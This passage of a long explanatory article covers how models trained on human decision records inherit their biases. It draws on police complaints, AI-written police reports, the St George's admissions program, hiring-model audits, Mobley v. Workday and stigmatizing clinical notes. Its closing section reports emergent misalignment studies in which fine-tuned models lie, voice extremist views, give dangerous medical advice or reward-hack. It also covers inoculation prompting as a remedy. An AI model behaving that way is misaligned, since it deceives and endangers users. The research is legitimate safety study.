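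They trained one model on the earlier findings and another on the later ones, then compared their predictions for the later period. Of the officers whom only the later model flagged, 22.1% later had a sustained complaint, compared with 6% of those whom only the earlier model flagged and 2.9% of the whole department. The earlier model therefore missed some of the riskiest officers because it was trained on findings from weak investigations. It was still useful, because officers whom both models flagged had the highest rate, at 27%.

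### Signal in dismissed complaints

Chicago sustained only 3.1% of on-duty complaints between 2010 and 2018. A developer who treated the rest as false would discard most of the available evidence. Stoddard and colleagues found that using only sustained complaints, rather than all complaints, cut a model's ability to predict misconduct by nearly half. They found the same pattern in public data from New York.

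A simpler comparison gives a similar result. Flagging every officer with a sustained complaint in the past five years would select about 7% of the force, and 3% of those officers later had another sustained complaint. Flagging the same number of officers by total complaints, sustained or not, raised that figure to 5%, so several unproven complaints were a better warning sign than one sustained complaint.

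Any particular dismissed complaint may still have been false. Investigators may also be more willing to believe a new complaint against an officer who already has many, which would produce some of the same pattern. But complaints come from people other than the officer, so they provide evidence that the officer's own reports lack. A developer choosing whose decisions a model should copy could use complaints to give some officers' decisions less weight, although this would not account for misconduct that nobody complains about.

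### From body-camera audio to a signed report

Officers' own accounts are changing too, because software now writes some of them. Hundreds of US departments use the best-known product, Draft One, from the body-camera company Axon. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes how the software transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and turns it into a written narrative, which the officer edits and approves. In a trial in Warren, Michigan, officers had to write as little as 10% of a report's narrative themselves.

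The software drafts the report from audio, so the draft includes a silent event only if someone mentions it. An officer who stops a person because of a bulge under a jacket must say so on camera or add it later. The stated reason for a stop may therefore still depend on the officer's word, even when software has written most of the report.

Supporters think report-writing software can help short-staffed departments do more. Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) reports Axon's claim that Draft One halves the time needed to write a report. But officers still have to check the text it drafts, and police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the software after a three-month trial showed no time savings, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Fradella and White discuss a study of 85 officers and 755 reports, and conclude that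 early research shows no gain in speed or accuracy.

In Heber City, Utah, AI software picked up a film playing in the background of a police call and wrote in the draft report that the officer had turned into a frog, an error that was easy to catch. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), the department kept using AI but reviewed the drafts more closely. The article also gives a hypothetical example of a worse error, in which a draft says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he actually reached "toward" it. The incorrect version reads just as naturally and could justify a search or a shooting.

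Fradella and White describe an error of this kind in an Australian test of Draft One. The software wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although she had said in the footage that there were no threats. An officer caught the mistake while testing the software on an old case, but a busy officer might not replay the recording. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use such software, and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

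Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, raises a different concern. Companies that sell report-writing software often sell other police technology, and could train the software to leave that technology out of reports or make it look good. Axon, for example, also makes the Taser stun gun, so its software may draft the report when an officer uses one.

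### Keeping the first draft

A reviewer who has only the signed report cannot tell which words came from the officer. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Axon had designed Draft One not to store its original drafts. SB 524, a California law passed that year, requires departments to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. According to a California Senate press release, departments must also identify who created the report and which footage it relied on.

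LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) explains that California's law requires every page of an AI-assisted report to name the AI program and disclose that AI wrote some or all of the report. Officers must also sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. A signature cannot guarantee a careful review, and a California Assembly analysis of the bill warned that officers might trust the software too much. EFF called the law a good first step, but said it was still unclear whether products like Draft One break existing rules on keeping records. Utah also has a law on AI-written reports.

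These rules also matter for anyone who later trains a model on the reports, though the reasoning here is untested inference. When New York officers copied a stock reason, auditors could notice the same phrase in unrelated cases. If one company's software writes thousands of reports, similar wording may mean only that officers used the same product. The software could also hide copying by rewording the same reason each time. If it had described "furtive movement" in 500 different ways in the invented stops above, the forms would have looked like 500 separate observations.

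A model trained on the signed reports would also learn much of its language from the model that drafted them, including any tendency to make ambiguous events sound clear. A developer who had the recording and the first draft could check what people said, what the software wrote and what the officer changed. This would make an officer who added a mention of a suspicious bulge only when editing the draft easier to identify than one who ticked a box on a paper form.

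## The St George's admissions program and later hiring systems

Every year, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a computer program to choose whom to interview. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, explains that Franglen studied how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until it made similar ones. This was behavioural cloning done by hand. By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

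The school hoped the program would save time and make selection more consistent. But the panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, later found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race, or roughly one for every eight interviews it granted.

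### Agreement with the panel

The measure of success was close agreement with the panel, which could not reveal a bias that the panel shared. An invented panel shows how little such a figure says about fairness. Suppose the panel grades applicants on merit but marks down one in five of them by an amount *d* because of their surnames. Merit has the same distribution in both groups, and *d* is in units of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A perfectly fair program, grading on merit alone, would have this correlation with the panel:

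r = 1 / √(1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × d²)

The term 0.2 × 0.8 × *d*² is the variance that the penalty adds to the panel's grades. If *d* = 1, the penalty puts an otherwise average applicant below 84% of those whom the panel did not mark down. But *r* is about 0.93, so the fair program would fall in the same 90–95% range as the unfair one at St George's. A developer who wanted a higher correlation would have to add the penalty to the program.

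The make-up of the student body was also misleading. About 12% of St George's students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Interpreting either figure required knowing who had applied, and the commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form.

Staff had several chances to stop the program. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns about discrimination, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had noticed at interviews that each application form had a handwritten number on it, but could not get a clear explanation from the dean.

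In late 1986 Collier happened to see Evans using the program and asked him to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37. Lower scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the commission. Collier wrote this personal account more than thirty years later, but the editorial confirms the bias and the complaint to the commission. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

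Collier's test would have been almost impossible to run on the panel, because a selector who has already seen an application can't judge it as new under a different name. The program could score the same application under both names, so the bias was easier to prove after the school had automated it.

### Requirements that follow the candidate

Hiring managers can usually give a respectable explanation for their decisions, whereas a score of 37 comes with none. In Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments on shifting job requirements, the applicants for one job, police chief, were either streetwise or formally educated. Participants considered education more important when a man had it than when a woman did.

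Suppose an employer chooses between a man and a woman 100 times and always picks the man. He is more educated in 50 cases and more streetwise in the other 50, and each file names his strength as the main requirement. A model given only the two candidates' strengths can't do better than chance, because each strength wins half the time. If the developer adds the stated requirement, the model can predict all 100 choices without data on gender, by picking the candidate with the required strength. A manager who used this model could get approval for any candidate by naming that candidate's strength as the requirement.

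Uhlmann and Cohen had their participants commit to hiring criteria in advance. A developer working from old files can't do that with managers, but could check whether the stated reason for a decision matches the requirements in the job advertisement, which the employer wrote before seeing the applicants.

US courts test employers' reasons with a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). In a hiring case, the applicant first shows that they belong to a protected group, were qualified, and were rejected, and that the employer kept looking for similarly qualified people. The employer must then state a legitimate reason for the rejection, but does not have to prove that this was the real reason. Finally, the applicant can try to show that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

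The company in that case had refused to rehire Percy Green, a Black mechanic, citing his part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. The Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who had done something comparably serious, and evidence of that would be in those employees' files rather than Green's.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who proves the employer's stated reason was false can still lose, because the judge or jury must also be persuaded that discrimination was the real reason. A developer therefore can't treat an employer's victory in court as proof that its stated reason was true.

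### Amazon's tool and a newer measure of accuracy

In the 2010s Amazon developed a résumé-ranking tool using résumés it had received over ten years, mostly from men. As Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) recount in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Amazon could make the tool ignore particular words but could not rule out that it would find other signs of gender. The company had already abandoned the tool when Reuters reported on it in 2018.

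Anzenberg and colleagues, who work for the hiring software company Eightfold, compared the company's model, trained on hiring data with safeguards against bias, with nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They removed names and other personal details from the résumés. For each racial group, they calculated the share of candidates who scored at or above the model's median, then divided the lowest group's share by the highest group's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Eightfold's model had a ratio of 0.957, while eight of the nine language models had ratios below 0.8.

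The résumés differed in content, so these ratios do not show how the models would treat equally qualified people. Anzenberg and colleagues also measured accuracy against human selection decisions, much as St George's had. They counted a candidate as successful if the employer had taken a step such as inviting them to an on-site interview or hiring them. Eightfold's model ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. A model would lose accuracy under this measure if it recommended someone an employer had wrongly rejected.

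### Audits that change only the name

Researchers can test whether a model treats equal candidates differently by repeating Collier's test on a large scale. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending fictitious applications under different names. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names less often.

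Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this design to fourteen language models. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. If *n* is the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only the white-named candidate got a yes, and *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, the gap in percentage points is:

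gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured the white-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues put the gap among human employers at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and type of job, while the headline figure from Kline, Rose and Walters was 2.1. None of the other thirteen models, all released in 2024 or later, significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A similar comparison of men and women showed the same pattern.

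| Model | White minus Black (percentage points) | Men minus women (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first reversed the bias that models had picked up from text and then moved them towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence for the reversal comes from a single model from 2023. Anzenberg and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no significant differences by race or gender in GPT-3.5, so even the reversal may depend on the prompt or the résumés.

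Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, examined the effect of later training more directly. They compared pre-trained models, which have only learned to predict ordinary text, with instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and human preferences. In all they tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, whose résumés stated their gender, race and whether they had a disability. Wang and colleagues then estimated how much each fact contributed to the choice:

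ln [P(choose i) / P(choose j)] = Σ β_d Δd + Σ δₖ Δxₖ + λ Δp

The Δ terms are differences between candidates *i* and *j*. Here *d* is a demographic trait, *xₖ* is a qualification such as years of education, and *p* is the position in which the résumé appeared. The weights *β*, *δ* and *λ* come from fitting the formula to the model's choices. For instruction-tuned models, the weight for being a woman was 0.119, so they would choose a woman over an otherwise equal man about 53 times in 100. They would choose a Black candidate over an otherwise equal white candidate about 52 times in 100, and a disabled candidate over an otherwise equal non-disabled one about 48 times.

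Human employers behave differently from the models, according to an analysis of 169 field experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, disabled applicants received 41% fewer, and women received 4% more than men. The comparison with the models is rough because an employer can reject both applicants, while the models had to choose one.

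Comparing ten pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions isolates the effect of the later training. It increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These increases are large partly because the pre-trained models chose almost at random and hardly responded to qualifications either. The later training also increased the weights on qualifications by 235–352%. Making choices less random magnifies every preference, as raising *β* does in the noisy-rationality formula. Relative to the weights on qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew by roughly 10–50%, while the penalty for disability shrank by at least a quarter.

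Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data is fully public. Safety examples supporting equal treatment of disabled people were 34% less common than those supporting gender equality and 40% less common than those supporting racial equality. That fits the results, but comparing three groups in one model family can't establish that the examples caused the difference.

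Many models now favour groups that employers have disfavoured, so both studies complicate the claim that models simply inherit employers' past bias. Neither study trained a model to match a particular employer's decisions, so they do not contradict what happened at St George's. An employer that fine-tuned one of these models on its own hiring files could teach it the employer's preferences, whichever groups the model favoured before. Favouring Black or female applicants can also be unlawful, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that plaintiffs from majority groups face the same standard as anyone else.

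### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday sites and was rejected each time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. However, the St George's case showed that a program can infer race from other details, and Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

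The court has mainly decided who can be sued and for what. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. Federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let the software reject applicants or move them forward. Lin imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. If agents could not be liable, nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination, because the employers would not know about it.

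Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The case continued on a theory of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. This theory suits learned bias better than the pretext test does, because the plaintiff does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. At this stage a judge assumes the factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

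Lin has since widened the case. In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. In June she allowed claims under California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Under that law, Workday is liable for its own conduct as an agent, even if its customers are not. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

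The court must next decide whether applicants can sue as a group. Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed collectively in 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class claims over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's response, filed on 10 November. The company argues that employers made the hiring decisions and that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from both the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not.

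If the plaintiffs' reports are representative, that comparison would be evidence against the software being the cause, though employers that switched the features on may differ in other ways. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case does not include it. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

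## Clinical notes that cast doubt on patients

A stop form or a hiring file justifies a decision its writer has already made, but a clinical note can also justify a later decision by someone else. If a doctor writes that a patient "insists" his pain is still 10 out of 10, the next doctor has a reason on file to give him less pain relief. Describing a patient as "noncompliant", meaning that he does not follow medical advice, can make it seem sensible to withhold a referral. An auditor with only the chart might then mistake undertreatment for good judgement.

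Notes can cast doubt on a patient subtly. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students to write notes, contrasts the phrases "with 10/10 pain" and "stating he has 10/10 pain". The first presents the pain as a fact, while the second makes it sound subjective and even suspicious. Researchers use the term "stigmatizing language" for wording that discredits, blames or belittles a patient.

*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) points out that such wording can outlast the visit because clinicians routinely copy and reuse notes. By one estimate, clinicians type only 18% of inpatient progress notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest. If one doctor writes "noncompliant" and four colleagues copy the sentence, it appears in notes by five people, although only one made the judgement.

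### How common the wording is

*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) searched 48,651 admission notes from a large academic hospital for words on published lists of terms to avoid. Such words appeared in 2.5% of all notes and 6.9% of notes about patients with diabetes. Notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain them than notes about white patients, a relative increase of about 27%. The notes had 1,932 authors, and differences between authors explained almost none of the variation. A developer therefore couldn't fix the problem by removing the notes of a few bad authors or by averaging over many authors.

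A word list can't judge context. A patient may really have stopped taking a drug, and Himmelstein and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may find this hard to record without a word such as "nonadherence". Their 2.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with their word counts, which include 1,293 uses of "refused" and 1,080 of "substance abuse", so the true share may be higher. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a large study that found stigmatizing language in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. Much of the difference probably comes from what researchers count.

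Some evidence links this language to worse care. In *Deadly Stigma*, Singh (2026) compared hospital patients just above the official cutoff for obesity with patients just below it, whose health was much the same. Those just above it received less diagnostic effort and were more likely to die in hospital. Stigmatizing language also rose at the cutoff among the most stigmatizing clinicians, who accounted for the rise in deaths. This doesn't show that the words caused the deaths, since the same attitude could produce both the words and the poorer care. But training a model on such records would still expose it to the words and the poorer care together.

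### Doctors who read the notes

Goddu and colleagues ran an experiment on 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Each read one of two notes about the same fictional man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. The medical information was identical, but one note used stigmatizing phrases from real charts at the participants' hospital. Students and residents who read the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes towards the patient. Residents who read it also chose less aggressive pain treatment, scoring 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for those who read the neutral note.

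More than half of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its writer had a negative attitude towards the patient. Goddu said in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) that participants, when prompted, also seemed able to reflect on how a note's wording conveys respect and empathy.

Residents had more negative attitudes than students, whichever note they read. One suggested explanation is that trainees pick up these attitudes from senior colleagues, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Because the notes were assigned at random, the experiment gives strong evidence that they influence their readers, but only weak evidence that doctors learn negative attitudes during training.

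Similarly, a language model may respond to the wording of the note it is reading, or it may have learned from past records to recommend less for certain patients. Rewriting the note could remove the wording that affects the model's recommendation, but would not undo what the model learned in training.

### Nine language models

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University adapted Goddu and colleagues' experiment to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used invented notes about sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm.

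Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each condition. The researchers then changed up to 21 words, phrases or sentences, seven for each of three types of stigmatizing language. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

| Type | Neutral wording | Stigmatizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
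| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

Each condition had 15 versions of the note: the neutral one, nine with a single type of language and five with a mixture. The researchers produced 128 variants of each version by changing the patient's name, age, gender and race. In the sickle cell notes, every patient was Black, and the researchers varied sexual orientation instead of race. Each model answered 1,920 queries per condition.

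The model had to choose one of four treatments. For sickle cell pain, the options were ketorolac (a painkiller that is not an opioid), morphine, a low dose of the stronger opioid hydromorphone, or a high dose of it. The least intensive option scored 0, the two intermediate ones 50 and the most intensive 100. The effect of the language is the difference between two averages:

Δ = (average score with stigmatizing language) − (average score with the neutral note)

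Suppose a model chose the most intensive treatment for all 128 neutral variants but an intermediate one for half of the stigmatizing variants. The average would fall from 100 to 75, so Δ would be −25.

All nine models recommended less intensive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes, although some barely changed their choices for certain conditions. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted most and GLM-5.0 least. Treatment scores fell most for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia scores fell most because the notes contain few objective findings to weigh against the doubt. Of the three types of stigmatizing language, doubt reduced scores the most.

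One stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and adding more increased the effect. A test on thousands of nearly identical notes can detect even a small shift, so significance alone doesn't show that one sentence matters much to a patient. The added sentences also differed from one another, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when clinicians copy the same one from note to note.

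Some of the changes also went beyond tone. A careful doctor might reasonably treat a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" differently from one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The scoring measures how intensive a treatment is, and more intensive treatment isn't always better. In the knee-pain case, for example, the top score went to ordering an MRI and referring the patient to a surgeon, which the patient had asked for. The results are convincing evidence that wording sways the models, but weaker evidence that the new recommendations were wrong.

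### Wording, race and attitudes

The wording had a far larger effect on treatment than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. Huang and colleagues compared these effects using Cramér's V, a measure of the strength of association. A hospital that tested a model only by changing the patient's race could therefore conclude that the model was fair and miss its response to the wording.

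In real notes, this wording is more common for Black patients, so a model that ignored a patient's stated race could still treat Black patients worse on average. Himmelstein and colleagues found that notes about Black patients were 0.67 percentage points more likely to contain it. Even if every such note led to the patient being denied treatment, this difference would lower Black patients' treatment rate by only 0.67 points relative to white patients'. A broader definition of stigmatizing language could give a much larger figure, and the harm to each affected patient could be serious either way.

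The models also answered a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes towards patients. Stigmatizing language lowered every model's attitude score for every condition, even where treatment choices hardly changed. Attitude scores fell the most for sickle cell disease, the condition where treatment scores fell the least. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation of the patient gets worse even when its treatment decision is fair.

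They did not examine the models' internal workings, and there is a simpler explanation. Four of the ten items are about how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice, abuse drugs or manipulate staff. The word "noncompliant" is evidence that the patient ignores medical advice, whatever the model's attitude. The treatment question also has only three possible scores, so a model could become more doubtful of the patient without changing its choice.

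Huang and colleagues describe the models as inheriting human bias, but they did not examine or vary the training data. Their experiment supports only the claim that a note sways a model that reads it. A model might respond to "claims" or "insists" because these words often express doubt in ordinary English, even if it had learned nothing from medical records.

### Longer reasoning and neutral rewriting

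Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the model that had shifted most for each condition. One was to set the model to reason for longer before answering. This reduced the effect but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. For Gemini on the cirrhosis notes, the benefit almost disappeared when the notes contained the most phrases.

The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and told the model to keep every important clinical fact and add nothing. Rewriting worked less well than longer reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much. Huang and colleagues conclude that models are poor at identifying stigmatizing language even though it influences them.

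The instruction to add nothing may be another reason. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient was unable to get his last refill of hydroxyurea, a drug for the disease. The stigmatizing version calls him "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea". A model can rewrite this as "has not taken hydroxyurea consistently", but it can't restore the fact that he was unable to get the refill, because the stigmatizing note omits it. Someone would have to ask the patient or the pharmacy.

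### Detectors trained for the task

A separate model trained to spot biased language can do much better, at least on notes like those it learned from. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, had clinicians label 1,015 excerpts from maternity notes at a New York hospital system as stigmatizing, privileging (favourable to the patient) or neutral. They measured each model by its F₁ score, calculated for each label and then averaged:

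F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Here *P* is how often the model is right when it applies a label, and *R* is the share of excerpts with that label that it finds. A perfect score is 1. GatorTron, a fairly small model pre-trained on clinical text, reached 0.96 after fine-tuning. Two models about 200 times larger reached 0.84 and 0.87 when prompted with carefully chosen instructions and examples. Prompted detectors are also sensitive to their settings. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) describes a study in which larger models worked best with less randomness in their output, while smaller models did better with more.

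GatorTron's score fell to 0.66 on excerpts from many specialties at a Boston hospital. The same word can mean different things in different departments. In a maternity note, "difficult extraction" describes a delivery, but in another department a "difficult historian" is a patient who gives a poor account of their illness. When Landi and colleagues trained the model on the Boston notes instead, it scored 0.80 on those notes and 0.71 on the maternity notes.

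A detector can also make more mistakes for some patients than for others. Xue and colleagues trained detectors on 754 notes, about half of which concerned transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. Their best model was 83% accurate, but the share of harmless notes it wrongly flagged differed by about 16 percentage points between gender-expansive patients and others. Using a different cutoff for each group reduced the gap to about 7 points without lowering overall accuracy. These gaps are uncertain because the test set had only 151 notes.

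Huang and colleagues did not test a separate detector because they considered an extra filtering model largely impractical in hospitals. GatorTron's small size weakens that objection. But flagging a phrase does not recover the facts the note's writer left out, so a better detector might still leave some of the bias in the treatment decision.

### Learning from biased treatment decisions

An earlier study by Adam, Yang and colleagues, *Write It Like You See It* (2022), provides evidence that a model can learn biased recommendations from training. They collected nursing notes from hospitals in Boston and New York, removed explicit mentions of race, and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or white. Given one Black and one white patient, the best model correctly identified which was which 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York.

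Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others may reflect how nurses saw their patients. In New York, the word "demanding" appeared in the notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. In an example from Boston, adding a description of a patient's family as "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction from Black to white.

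Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten of the Boston notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time, and about three-quarters of their answers were complete guesses. This is limited evidence that models outperform doctors, because the researchers deliberately chose four notes that a model got right, four it got wrong and two on which it was unsure. The best model also had all the notes from a patient's stay, while the physicians saw one at a time. Still, the result suggests that a doctor checking a model's advice might not notice that the model was relying on race.

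To test the effect on treatment, Adam and colleagues took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients and invented the treatment decisions. They randomly assigned half the patients a condition that called for treatment, then made treatment less likely for Black patients who had it. They trained a model on these decisions, using as inputs the notes, without explicit mentions of race, and whether each patient had the condition. The model's recommendations differed by about 3 percentage points when the treatment rates in the training data differed by 10, and by nearly 10 when they differed by 30. The model probably reproduced only part of the disparity because it could not identify race perfectly.

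This supports the claim that a model can learn to undertreat patients from past decisions, although the decisions were synthetic and the experiment did not isolate stigmatizing language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied stigmatizing language more directly and found that it affected a model that predicted deaths from hospital notes. But such a model learns from notes in training and also reads notes to make predictions, so the result does not show at which stage the language had its effect. A direct test would train two copies of a model on records that differ only in their wording, then give both copies the same neutral notes.

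Removing stigmatizing phrases from the training notes would probably not be enough to prevent the problem Adam and colleagues found. When they removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the model still ranked patients correctly 73% of the time in Boston. The model would also still learn to predict the biased treatment decisions, unless the developer replaced those targets with something else, such as patients' self-reported pain.

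## Training experiments on the reasons attached to bad behaviour

Researchers can directly test what a model learns from a written reason by training two copies of it on the same behaviour and changing only the reason. They have done this with computer code, where they can produce as many examples as they need and know which ones are bad.

### Insecure code with and without an excuse

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then expressed extremist views, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind.

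The experiment had two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the user's message to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the legitimate purpose explains the assistant's behaviour without implying that the assistant is malicious.

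The code was identical with and without the excuse, so the excuse must have made the difference. But the excuse was also true within each example, because the user had asked for insecure code. This differs from a false ground on a stop form, which does not make the stop lawful.

Emergent misalignment is less common than the first results suggested. The best-known rate, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers selected after seeing the answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 models with publicly available parameters showed it in both training runs. Those two each had more than 200 billion parameters.

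The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that produced it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill the model was learning, which was writing insecure code. But if an institution trained a model on its stop forms, the equivalent skill would be recommending unlawful stops, and early stopping would leave most of it in place.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

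If a legitimate request makes bad examples less harmful, a developer could add such requests on purpose. Two teams published this idea in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. They added an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then left it out when they tested the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested harmless habits by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Including an instruction to speak Spanish in each example kept the model from using Spanish on other questions after training. It answered them in English but still often used capitals.

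Schreiber and Goldstein then tried three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task), and a set of odd but harmless tastes in art and music. A single instruction describing the assistant as malicious greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three. For insecure code on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, they report a drop from about 20% to about 3%.

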